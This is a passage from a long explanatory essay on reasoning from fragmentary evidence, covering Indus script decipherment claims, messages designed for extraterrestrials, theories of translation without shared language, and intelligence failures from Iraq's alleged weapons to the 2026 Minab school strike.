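As a control, Raj and his collaborator scrambled the signs on the seals and tried to read them again. They reasoned that if the scrambled seals were unreadable, the pattern in the real ones would be genuine. But scrambling changes only the order of the signs, and Rajesh Rao's measurements in 2009 had already suggested that the order isn't random. The real seals should therefore fit a scheme of openings and closings better than scrambled ones do, even if every proposed word is wrong. The control can support step 2, but it gives little support to steps 3 and 4.

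Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that the choice of names might favour those that are easy to express in pictures, so he put Japanese through the same code. The code also produced a Japanese "reading" of the same seal. Nobody thinks the people of the Indus cities spoke Japanese, so this reading shows what the method can produce by chance. The freedom in steps 3 and 4 partly explains the result. If each sign allowed a choice of 20 words, a five-sign seal would have 3.2 million possible readings, and some of them would probably resemble names in almost any language.

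Garlapati concluded that nobody has deciphered the Indus script. His test shows that a readable seal is very weak evidence for the method, but one seal can't show whether Japanese fits the whole collection as well as Tamil does. To find that out, someone would have to run Japanese and several other unrelated languages on all the seals, with name lists of the same size, and compare the scores.

Raj's result also conflicts with the Sanskrit reading in Yajnadevam's *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* (2024), which treats the signs as consonants and vowels instead of whole words, so at most one of the two can be right.

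Specialists who favour a Dravidian language, the family that includes Tamil, have claimed much less. In many Dravidian languages, *mīn* means both "fish" and "star", so a fish sign could represent the name of a star. In *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, Asko Parpola says he has proposed readings of this kind for about two dozen signs, and that they are at least partly verifiable. He does not think the inscriptions found so far make a complete decipherment possible.

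## Could a message be understood by someone who shares no culture with its sender?

The people who carved the Indus seals wrote for readers who already knew the signs. A sender who wants strangers to understand can help them much more, for example by repeating each new word in hundreds of examples. This adds redundancy, which Claude Shannon suggested reducing in secret messages, by deleting vowels, to give an enemy less help. Coyne (2021), in *Cryptography for space aliens*, calls the practice of helping the reader "anticryptography", a term from David Kahn's history of codebreaking. Most work on it concerns messages to extraterrestrials, about whom a sender can assume almost nothing.

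### Teaching arithmetic with dots

In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, a language designed to teach itself by radio. Freudenthal (1980), in *Towards a Cosmic Language*, starts with a deliberate mistake. Suppose a message consists of four dots, a new signal that he calls POF, two dots, another new signal called RIK, and six dots:

4 POF 2 RIK 6

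POF seems to mean "plus" and RIK "equals". But POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", because 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6. Every other correct sum fits both readings too, so more examples of this kind would not help. Freudenthal's solution was to introduce one unknown word at a time, with equality before addition:

| Lesson | What the sender transmits |
|---|---|
| Equality | •••• = •••• |
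| Addition | •••• + •• = •••••• |
| Binary numerals | •••• = 100 |
| Variables | 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, then 3 + 11 = 11 + 3, and eventually 3 + A = A + 3 |
| Questions | ?x x + 2 = 7, then x = 5 |

Juba and Sudan (2007) object in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* that it is unclear how many examples are enough. The number can be calculated for a particular rival meaning. If "=" meant "is at least", every example of equality would still be true. But a sender who picked true examples of "is at least" at random, using the numbers from 1 to 10, would choose two equal numbers only 10 times in 55. Each example of equality therefore adds about 2.5 bits of evidence for "equals", and ten add about 25. However, the receiver still has to think of the right meaning and guess how the sender chooses examples.

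### Teaching "good" and "bad"

In Lincos, the sender next teaches units of time by transmitting a long dash and then its length in seconds. After several dashes of different lengths, the receiver should notice that the number is always proportional to the length.

Human behaviour is much harder to convey, because the sender can't yet describe bodies or places. Freudenthal therefore wrote a kind of radio play in which the characters talk about mathematics. Bassi's 1992 survey of Lincos, *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, quotes a scene in which one character asks another to solve 4*x* = 10. The second answers 10/4, and the first says *Mal*. The second then tries 1/4 and gets another *Mal*, but when the second answers 5/2, the first says *Ben*.

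Freudenthal intended *Ben* to mean "good" and *Mal* to mean "bad". *Mal* can't mean "false", because the character's answer, 10/4, is true but not simplified. In this scene, however, *Mal* could also mean "carry on" and *Ben* "stop". Other scenes might rule out this reading, but only for a receiver who already has some idea that one being can approve of what another does.

Words for mental states have the same problem. If one character asks what 2 + 2 is, a second answers 4, and the first says that the second "knows", the new word could just as well mean "answered". Freudenthal thought this example insufficient and added less direct ones, such as "Hi knows what I have asked", where Hi is a character's name. Later scenes cover promising, forbidding and being polite.

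Freudenthal openly assumed that the receivers' minds would be like ours. According to Bassi, this means they must have a similar sense of number, hear a pause as a separator, and handle context and implication roughly as people do. They must also follow invented events as a theatre audience would. Even with these assumptions, Freudenthal needed several hundred pages to teach about 200 words besides the mathematical and logical ones.

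### A picture in 1,679 bits

A sender can also try pictures. On 16 November 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico broadcast 1,679 bits towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The only way to write 1,679 as a product of two smaller numbers is 23 × 73. A receiver who suspects a picture therefore has just two rectangles to try, and only the one 23 dots wide and 73 high gives a recognisable image.

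Losing a single bit would leave 1,678 bits, and the only factors of that number, 2 × 839, would not give a sensible picture. A receiver could still find the width by trying rows of different lengths, because dots in a picture tend to match the dots above them. Bill Tutte found the first wheel of the Tunny cipher machine in much the same way.

The picture shows the numbers from 1 to 10, the atomic numbers of five elements, the chemical make-up of DNA and its double helix, a person, the solar system and the telescope. After recovering the grid, the receiver must still realise that some patterns are numbers and others are drawings, and that an outline represents a solid body. The person and the DNA molecule are drawn at similar sizes, although a person is vastly larger. Earth is out of line with the other planets, closer to the human figure, which a human reader may take to mean "we live here".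 The number 14 beside the figure gives its height in wavelengths of the signal, which are 12.6 centimetres each, so the height is 176 centimetres.

The art historian Ernst Gombrich had criticised an earlier picture, the plaque on the Pioneer 10 space probe, for relying on such conventions. The plaque used an arrow to show the probe's path. In *The Visual Image* (1972), Gombrich pointed out that an arrowhead would mean nothing to beings who had never had anything like a bow and arrow.

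National Geographic quotes a complaint that the astronomer Frank Drake created about 90 percent of the Arecibo message, and that a wider range of people should design the next one. A more varied group would probably notice conventions peculiar to one culture, but might miss those that all humans share.

### Trials on other humans

In 1962, Drake tried an earlier message on people, sending 551 bits to nine scientists who had attended a meeting with him on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Since 551 is 19 × 29, the length also suggests arranging the bits in a grid. According to Scientific American, the resulting picture included a human, the solar system, and atoms of carbon and oxygen.

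Only one of the nine, the engineer Bernard Oliver, decoded it. He replied with a string of bits forming a martini glass with an olive in it. This proved that he had found the grid, but not that he had understood everything in Drake's picture. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had seen the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers decoded it too. Heller (2017) tells this story in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* and thinks that even an educated person could hardly have interpreted the picture. Some of the other eight scientists may not have tried hard, but all nine shared Drake's culture and knew his subject.

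René Heller, an astrophysicist, ran a much larger test in 2016. He posted a message of 1,902,341 bits on social media. That number equals 7 × 359 × 757, and the bits formed seven pages of 359 by 757 dots. The first page was a frame, the next two contained counting and prime numbers, and the rest were pictures with numbers above them. By the deadline he had received 66 correct solutions, the first a day after he posted the message. About half the solvers had used hints or spoilers from online discussions.

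Heller's message used the wavelength of its own signal to set a scale for length. One page gave the wavelength as 1.6368 × 10³⁴ units, and another, with a picture of an alien, gave the alien's height as 6.048 × 10³⁴ units, about 3.7 times as much. A solver who knew that the wavelength was 66.3 centimetres could work out that the alien was 2.45 metres tall without knowing what the unit was.

But nothing in the message identified that second number as a height. Solvers knew what to look for because Heller had asked them for the aliens' height, lifespan and four other facts. He acknowledged that these questions biased the test, and that a real message might have several equally plausible readings.

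*A Sign in Space*, an art project led by Daniela de Paulis, gave people much less guidance. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted the project's message to Earth. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that a community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the radio data within 10 days. It looked like white dots on a black background, and they named it "Starmap". People proposed hundreds of interpretations, including braille, Morse code and origami.

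In June 2024 Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli sent de Paulis a solution. After long periods of running computer simulations, they had turned the dots into a diagram of five amino acids, which are building blocks of proteins. ESA describes the message as decoded but its interpretation as still open. The case shows that a correct picture may not settle what the sender wanted to say, since amino acids could be a greeting, a recipe or a warning. It doesn't show that people would never agree about a real message, because de Paulis deliberately left the meaning of this one open.

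### Would everyone discover counting?

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave a reason to expect aliens to share at least our arithmetic. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he describes examining thousands of the simplest possible computer programs with his student Daniel Bobrow. Most stopped, erased their data or repeated themselves uselessly. The few that did anything interesting all counted in some way. Minsky argued that any mind exploring simple ideas would find the same useful ones, because there are so few.

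His argument supports Freudenthal's choice of a first lesson, but it gives no similar reason to expect that aliens would recognise a drawing of a person or a polite request. Even aliens who shared our idea of arithmetic would not necessarily share our symbols for it.

The novelist and scholar Umberto Eco asked whether anyone can teach a language without pointing. Even pointing is ambiguous. In an example Eco takes from philosophers of language, an explorer hears someone speak while pointing and can't tell whether the word names an object, describes an event or is a refusal to answer. Lincos partly avoids this problem for numbers, because four dots are an example of four, but no radio signal is an example of a promise in the same way.

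Mathematics also lets receivers test their understanding, because someone who confuses "plus" with "times" will soon find that the sums are wrong. A misunderstanding of a word like "polite" may never lead to a contradiction.

### A warning for 10,000 years

The United States has faced a version of this problem on Earth. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores radioactive waste, including plutonium, deep in a bed of salt. Federal rules required the designers to plan warnings that would last 10,000 years, when about three-quarters of any plutonium-239 will remain. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) presents the proposals of two teams of experts, one of which included Frank Drake.

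The experts could assume far more than Drake had in 1974, because future intruders would be human, with the same bodies as ours, and would probably recognise a frightened face. But few English speakers today can read the English of a thousand years ago. The proposals therefore combined large earthworks, pictures of faces and texts in several languages, in levels ranging from "people made this" to a technical description of the waste.

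Pictures can be misread too. If a comic strip shows someone drilling, falling ill and dying, a person who reads it in the opposite direction sees a miraculous recovery. A skull and crossbones may suggest poison, pirates or a festival.

An intruder might also understand a warning and ignore it. One proposed text said that the site was "not a place of honor" and contained nothing of value. A treasure hunter could take that as a sign that something valuable was hidden there. Designers can test their markers on people from many cultures today, but not on people living thousands of years from now.

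### Strangers who can check the result

Some misunderstandings would go unnoticed. Juba and Sudan imagine an alien, Alice, who uses "left" for "right" and "clockwise" for "anticlockwise". If she swapped every such pair consistently, she and a human called Bob could have a conversation that made perfect sense to both of them. Juba and Sudan therefore ask whether Bob can get what he wants from Alice, even if he never learns what her words mean.

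Suppose Bob wants Alice to give him the prime factors of a large number. He guesses how to put the question in her language and how to read her reply. He doesn't have to trust her, because he can check each answer by multiplying the factors he thinks she has given him. If the product is wrong, he tries another interpretation.

Juba and Sudan prove that this approach works for the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Alice must be able to solve these problems and willing to help somebody who speaks her language. Outside that class, whatever method Bob uses, there is some helpful Alice whom he will misunderstand.

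The search can be hopelessly slow. If Alice ignores every message that doesn't begin with a certain password, Bob can only guess. At a million guesses a second, he could try every 40-bit password in 13 days, but trying every 80-bit password would take about 38 billion years. Juba and Sudan show that no general method can avoid this kind of growth if a standard conjecture about computing is true. Bob can do better only if he has some idea of what Alice's language is like.

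Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extend the idea to other goals. A computer that doesn't know which format a printer uses can try every format, if it can tell whether the page printed correctly. They call this ability to detect progress "sensing", and prove that no universal method for a task with a definite end can work without it.

The senders of the Arecibo message have no such feedback, because a reply from M13 would take about 50,000 years to arrive. The receivers could check their guesses only against the message itself. Juba and Sudan suggest helping them by sending a hard puzzle followed by its solution. The receivers could easily verify the solution but would have had great difficulty finding it, so a correct solution would be good evidence of an intelligent sender.

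### Translation without a dictionary

Sometimes a translator has plenty of text in an unknown language but nobody to question and no translated examples. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when translation is still possible. They illustrate the idea with a reader who knows four English sentences and sees three in Welsh:

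| English | Welsh |
|---|---|
| sharks eat salmon | *bwytaodd siarc siarc* |
| salmon eat herring | *bwytaodd eog bennog* |
| sharks eat sharks | *bwytaodd siarc eog* |
| herring eat mysidacea (tiny crustaceans) | |

*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so those two match. The other animal that occurs with *siarc* is *eog*, which must be "salmon", and *bennog* is then "herring". Of the 24 ways to match the three Welsh animals to the four English ones, only this one fits.

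The sentence about sharks eating sharks is essential. Without it, a reader would learn from the Welsh only that a *siarc* eats an *eog* and an *eog* eats a *bennog*. The three words could mean shark, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysidacea. Repeating the two Welsh facts a million times would not show which translation is right.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, the proportion of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times:

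log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *r* is the number of things the unknown language mentions, *n* is the number in the known one, and *d* is the average number of facts about each. *α* measures how closely the two sets of facts agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Increasing *m*, the number of sentences collected, shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks when the languages record more facts about each thing or agree about more of them. A richer language can be easier to translate because each word has more connections that help identify it.

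Their second model makes no assumptions about grammar. It uses the fact that some statements, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are absurd in any language. A wrong translation method will eventually produce such nonsense, and a language model can detect it. In one example, a passage mentions a reef and then sea turtles. Mistranslating "reef" as "ocean basin" makes the passage about 10,000 times less probable.

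These results are about simplified, invented languages. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the first model with at most 9 unknown items and 10 known ones, and found that richer languages were indeed easier to translate. For a test that small, the formal limit on the error is far above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. The results also don't account for how long a computer would take to find the best translation.

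Project CETI studies sperm whales, which exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. As part of the project, *Contextual and Combinatorial Structure in Sperm Whale Vocalisations* (Sharma et al., 2024) analysed 8,719 codas and found that the whales vary their rhythm and tempo and sometimes add an extra click. This is evidence that the system is richer than biologists had recognised, but it doesn't show what any coda means. Whales and people both know about calves, food and danger, which may give a translator some common ground, but English has few words for what a whale perceives through echolocation.

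A fluent translation of whale calls could still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. A program that selects for plausible English will also tend to produce what people already expect whales to say. A better test than fluency would be to play codas to previously unrecorded whales and use the translations to predict how they will respond.

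## When has inference from fragments gone wrong?

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile factories for making them, and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States discovered that it had misread Iraq only after invading in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of investigators, found no nuclear weapons work after 1991, no mobile factories and no substantial stockpiles.

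A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on the failure in 2005. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* says that the agencies had good reasons to suspect at first that Iraq was hiding weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War they had thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq later admitted to about 30,000. Its nuclear programme had also been far bigger than anyone had realised, and it had spent years obstructing inspectors. The commission criticised analysts for letting this suspicion harden into a presumption and interpreting every new piece of evidence in light of it.

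### Tubes that fitted a rocket

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy, and they later got samples from a seized shipment. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely casings for the Nasser 81, a small rocket that Iraq already made.

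The tubes were made of the same alloy as the casings Iraq had used in 1996 and had exactly the same dimensions. A centrifuge built from them would have had only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of the prototype Iraq had built before the Gulf War.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that they would be. But the strength of evidence depends on how probable it is under each explanation. An exact match with an Iraqi rocket was almost certain if the tubes were for rockets, but would have been a coincidence, with a chance of perhaps 1 in 100, if they were for centrifuges. With these illustrative figures, the match multiplies the odds in favour of rockets by about 100, or 6.6 bits. Iraq could also have chosen the dimensions as a disguise, but the former head of its enrichment programme later said that rockets would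 have been a poor cover story because Iraq had trouble importing anything.

The CIA's confidence came partly from the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons, who said the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. The two main rocket analysts among them didn't know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, an Iraqi rocket copied from an Italian one. A CIA officer suggested getting the Italian rocket's specifications, but the agency refused in early September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They also thought that paying up to $17.50 a tube showed how important the purchase was, though an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less precise version. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* attributes much of the nuclear misjudgement to "sheer technical incompetence".

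Some facts did count against the explanation that the tubes were for rockets. The Iraq Survey Group found that in the months before the war Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while still seeking very precise ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucracy and to engineers' fear of their superiors. An analyst in 2002 could reasonably have been unsure about the tubes' purpose, but the agencies called them "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme.

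### One informant and a hundred reports

The claims about mobile factories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He talked to a foreign intelligence service, which refused to let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports.

The October 2002 estimate cited multiple sources for the factories. The three besides Curveball had each supplied a single report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice calling one of them a fabricator, but it had failed to withdraw his report, so analysts went on using it. Another took back his story in 2003. The CIA declared Curveball's reports fabricated in May 2004.

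Suppose that before anyone heard from Curveball, the odds that Iraq had mobile factories were 1 to 4. Suppose also that a man in his position would be four times as likely to describe them if they existed as if they didn't. His first report then raises the odds to evens. After that he will probably stick to his story whether it is true or not, so his later reports add very little. The result depends heavily on how an analyst counts them:

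| How the analyst counts the evidence | Likelihood ratio | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball once | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Curveball once, plus three weak sources with ratios of 1.2 each | 6.9 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| Four independent sources with ratios of 4 each | 256 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Ten of Curveball's reports, as if from ten people | about 1 million | 262,000 to 1 | 99.9996% |

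CIA analysts often couldn't tell whether a series of reports came from one person or several. The commission also thought the short articles the president received each morning gave an impression of growing confirmation, even when they all relied on the same source. Americans monitoring Japanese radio had made a similar mistake in 1941, when they had three matching clues that a carrier was still in Japan, but all three came from a single radio operator who had been relocated.

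Conclusions about one subject can also come to depend on a source about another. A senior analyst of chemical weapons told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Satellite pictures then seemed to show more activity at ammunition depots. But the number of pictures taken of suspected weapons sites had more than doubled, and the analysts didn't know how large the increase was. Some of the apparent rise in activity may have come from taking more pictures.

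### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Satellite pictures of one site showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly used. Analysts suggested that the wall might be temporary and meant to deceive them. A CIA memorandum similarly said that UN inspectors' "years of fruitless searches" for the factories indicated that they were well hidden.

There is some truth in that reasoning, which makes it tempting. Suppose an analyst starts with three possibilities and then learns that a search has found nothing:

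| Possibility | Before the search | Chance of finding nothing | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories exist and are well hidden | 40% | 95% | 58% |
| Factories exist and are badly hidden | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| No factories | 20% | 100% | 30% |

The probability that the factories exist and are well hidden has risen from 40 to 58 percent, but the probability that they exist at all has fallen from 80 to 70 percent. A failed search can't make their existence more probable, because a search is at least as likely to find nothing if the factories don't exist as if they do.

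Analysts had effectively begun to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a reliable, very well-placed source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Several sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss these reports as disinformation. One source said Iraq would never admit having none, because looking defenceless in the Middle East would be suicidal. If that was right, Iraq would obstruct inspectors whether or not it had anything to hide, so the obstruction was weak evidence of weapons.

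The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that the public still couldn't tell whether the White House had pushed too hard, and an admission in the commission's own report supports this objection. The Department of Energy had rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on other evidence that the commission calls flimsy. The department's analyst denied any pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

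### Explaining away an army

In 1973 Israeli analysts explained away signs of an attack. Israel's military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the Concept". It had been a fair description of Egyptian policy, but by late 1972 President Sadat had decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons.

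On 25 September 1973, King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. In the first days of October, a young Israeli intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that Egypt's large military exercise by the Suez Canal was a cover for a real crossing. His superiors didn't pass his report up. Then the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. On 5 October, Israeli military intelligence still rated war improbable, and the next day Egypt and Syria attacked.

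The analysts had some reason to be confident. In the spring, Israel had taken costly precautions in response to similar Egyptian preparations, and no attack had come. Troops by the canal were therefore weaker evidence than they now seem. The families' departure was much stronger evidence, because the Soviet Union had no reason to evacuate them for an exercise.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

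In March, the Pentagon began investigating a strike on a school in Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an internal review said faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The AI system, Palantir's Maven, combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to suggest targets.

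Some headlines went further and singled out AI as the cause, including *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) and the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Both articles rely on the Bloomberg investigation, which listed AI as one factor among several. They repeat their source without corroborating it, as happened with Curveball's reports.

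Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), again citing Bloomberg, said the report was nearly finished but the Pentagon would withhold it until after the 3 November elections. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

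The use of Maven is not itself evidence that it caused the mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the Pentagon, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so it would almost certainly have been in use at Minab whether or not it contributed to the error. To judge its role, we would need to know what Maven showed the people who approved the target, how old the images were and whether anyone checked them. If the officials' account is right, newer images might have prevented the strike, but analysing the old ones faster would not have.

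### Forty facts about a horse

Collecting more information seems a natural response to such failures. The psychologist Paul Slovic tested how well this works with eight expert handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) made the experiment well known among analysts.

Slovic showed the handicappers a list of 88 facts available about each horse, such as the weight it would carry and its jockey's record. Each handicapper chose the 5 facts he would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. Slovic then gave them real data from 40 past races, with the names removed. They predicted each race four times, with more facts each time, and said how confident they were.

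Eight handicappers were, on average, as accurate with 5 facts as with 40. With more facts, three got worse, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight became steadily more confident. Intel Today's *Spy Quotes* (2020) points out that their confidence was realistic only when they had the least information.

Eight people and 40 races are too few to rule out a small improvement in accuracy. The handicappers also picked the most useful facts first, so the later ones probably overlapped with the earlier ones. Someone who treats overlapping facts as independent will become more confident without becoming more accurate, as an analyst might with Curveball's reports. *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* (Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie, 2008) describes three studies in which extra information again raised people's confidence more than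 their accuracy.

More information can still help despite the experiment's result, and it helps most when it can distinguish between the possible explanations. One more fact about the tubes, the dimensions of the Nasser 81, would have helped the army's rocket analysts more than everything else in their files.

### Is AF short of water?

In May 1942, American codebreakers in Hawaii were reading parts of Japanese naval messages about a coming attack on a place called AF. Joseph Rochefort's team believed that AF was Midway, a small American atoll in the Pacific, but some officers in Washington disagreed. To find out, Jasper Holmes, who worked with Rochefort, suggested having Midway's garrison announce in an unencrypted radio message that its desalination plant had broken down. The Americans sent the order to Midway by undersea cable, which the Japanese couldn't intercept.

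Within days the codebreakers read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water.

Suppose that, if AF was Midway, there was a 1 in 2 chance that the Japanese would pick up the announcement and repeat it in a message the Americans could read. If AF was somewhere else, the chance of a report that week about its water supply was perhaps 1 in 1,000. The Japanese message therefore multiplied the odds in favour of Midway by about 500, or 9 bits. Silence would have halved the odds. Rochefort's team ran a test that could have counted against their theory, whereas the CIA turned down a similarly easy test when it decided not to look up the Italian rocket.

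Codebreakers can seldom arrange such a clear test. It worked because the Americans controlled the news from Midway and the Japanese didn't suspect their messages were being read. If they had suspected it, they could have used the same trick to send the American fleet to the wrong place.

### Which cases people remember

Midway is famous partly because the guess was right. Suppose analysts make 200 bold guesses and 20 are correct. If half of the successes become well known but only 1 in 50 of the failures do, people will hear about 10 successes and 3 or 4 failures. Nearly three-quarters of the guesses they know of will be correct, although only a tenth of all the guesses were. Readers know how Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, but few could name any of the dozens of people who have claimed to read the Phaistos Disc.

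Secrecy can hide successes. Britain kept its work on Enigma secret for about 30 years, whereas wars and disasters lead to public inquiries. The famous successes and official investigations therefore don't show how often inference from fragments works.

Hindsight distorts the individual cases too. Anyone who knows that Egypt attacked will notice Siman-Tov's report and overlook the alarm in the spring, when no attack came. The political scientist Robert Jervis warned against this in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), which examines the inquiries into Iraq, and argued that a judgement can be wrong and still be reasonable. He thought active weapons programmes were the most plausible explanation of the evidence, given Iraq's history and behaviour. In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to the truth.

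The commission largely agrees about the overall conclusion, since it doubts that studying Saddam Hussein's political situation would have changed the agencies' minds. Jervis's defence is much weaker for the tubes, because the decisive facts were available at the time. Lower confidence would also have mattered. A president told that Iraq probably has biological weapons, mainly on the word of one man whom no American has been allowed to question, may decide differently from one told simply that it has them.

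### Do structured methods help?

Intelligence agencies have adopted formal methods to prevent these errors. The best known is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts write the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark which evidence contradicts each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should stop them from collecting only evidence that supports their first idea.

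David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method on intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). Analysts who had just been trained in it were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of colleagues who used no particular method. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 percent. This was one small study of an artificial problem, but it is better evidence of whether the method works than the method's popularity is.

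The Iraq case also exposes two weaknesses in the table. An analyst can mark almost every item, including a wall, an empty site or a denial, as consistent with the explanation "Iraq is hiding its weapons", so that explanation will have the least evidence against it. And if the analyst lists a hundred reports from one man on separate lines, his story will look much better supported than it is.

A simpler technique, listing reasons why one's answer might be wrong, has some experimental support. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions and had some of them write down reasons for or against their answers. Confidence became more realistic when people listed reasons against their answers, but not when they listed only supporting reasons.

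Organisations can give a separate team the job of objecting. The commission recommended groups "licensed to be troublesome", but considered them only a partial solution. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973, and Hamas's attack in October 2023 still surprised the country, though one failure can't show how many others the unit prevented. The Iraq estimate included dissents from the State Department and the Department of Energy, but they did little to change its overall conclusion.

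Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence, because the organisers record every prediction in advance and so can't forget the failures. Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 world events in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015). The more accurate forecasters tended to be more open-minded and to update their forecasts more often. Forecasters also tended to be more accurate if they had training in probability or worked in teams that discussed their reasons. But these questions had clear answers within two years, whereas the CIA couldn't check its estimate of Iraq until after the invasion.

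## How much of each feat came from background knowledge, and could a stronger reasoner do without it?

The US Army's rocket analysts misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes partly because they didn't know the dimensions of one rocket, which even a stronger reasoner could not have worked out from the tubes. At Bletchley Park, codebreakers relied on guessing phrases in the messages to find Enigma keys. A modern computer can often find the key without such a guess, so a stronger reasoner could have managed without them.

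| Case | Data observed | Knowledge from outside | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet power grid | A censored photograph | Over 100 documents, other photographs, how control rooms work | U-2 pictures |
| Enigma messages | Ciphertexts | Rotor wiring, stock phrases, operators' habits | The rest of the message turned into German |
| Enigma wiring | 60 to 80 message openings a day | The machine's general plan, two months of keys | Two months of messages became readable |
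| Tunny | About 8,400 characters from one depth | German, how teleprinter ciphers add a key | Later messages became readable |
| German tanks | Numbers on chassis, gearboxes and wheels | How factories numbered parts, how many wheels a mould makes | German records |
| Japanese fleet, 1933 | Call signs, times and frequencies | Organisation lists, earlier intercepts | Decrypts three years later |
| Smart-card keys | Often thousands of power traces | The published design of the cipher | The key deciphers a message |
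| A road in Galicia | One picture | Roofs, trees and signposts of many countries | The game's own answer |
| Linear B | About 3,000 inscriptions | Greek, Cretan place names, Cypriot signs | A newly excavated tablet |
| Urquhart's couplet | 64 numbers | English and the book around the cipher | A rhyme and a fitting subject |
| Iraqi tubes | Samples and purchase attempts | A belief that Iraq was hiding weapons | Investigators found no nuclear programme |

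Solvers with less data generally needed more knowledge. The smart-card attackers knew little about the chip but could take millions of measurements, whereas Urquhart's 64 numbers are meaningless without his book. In the Iraqi case, the analysts treated a false belief as knowledge, and it misled them.

Some guesses could also be checked faster than others. A codebreaker with a wrong key saw gibberish within minutes and tried again. The tank analysts could not see German records until the war ended, so they could not use them to correct their methods during the war.

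### Knowing German and knowing the weather station

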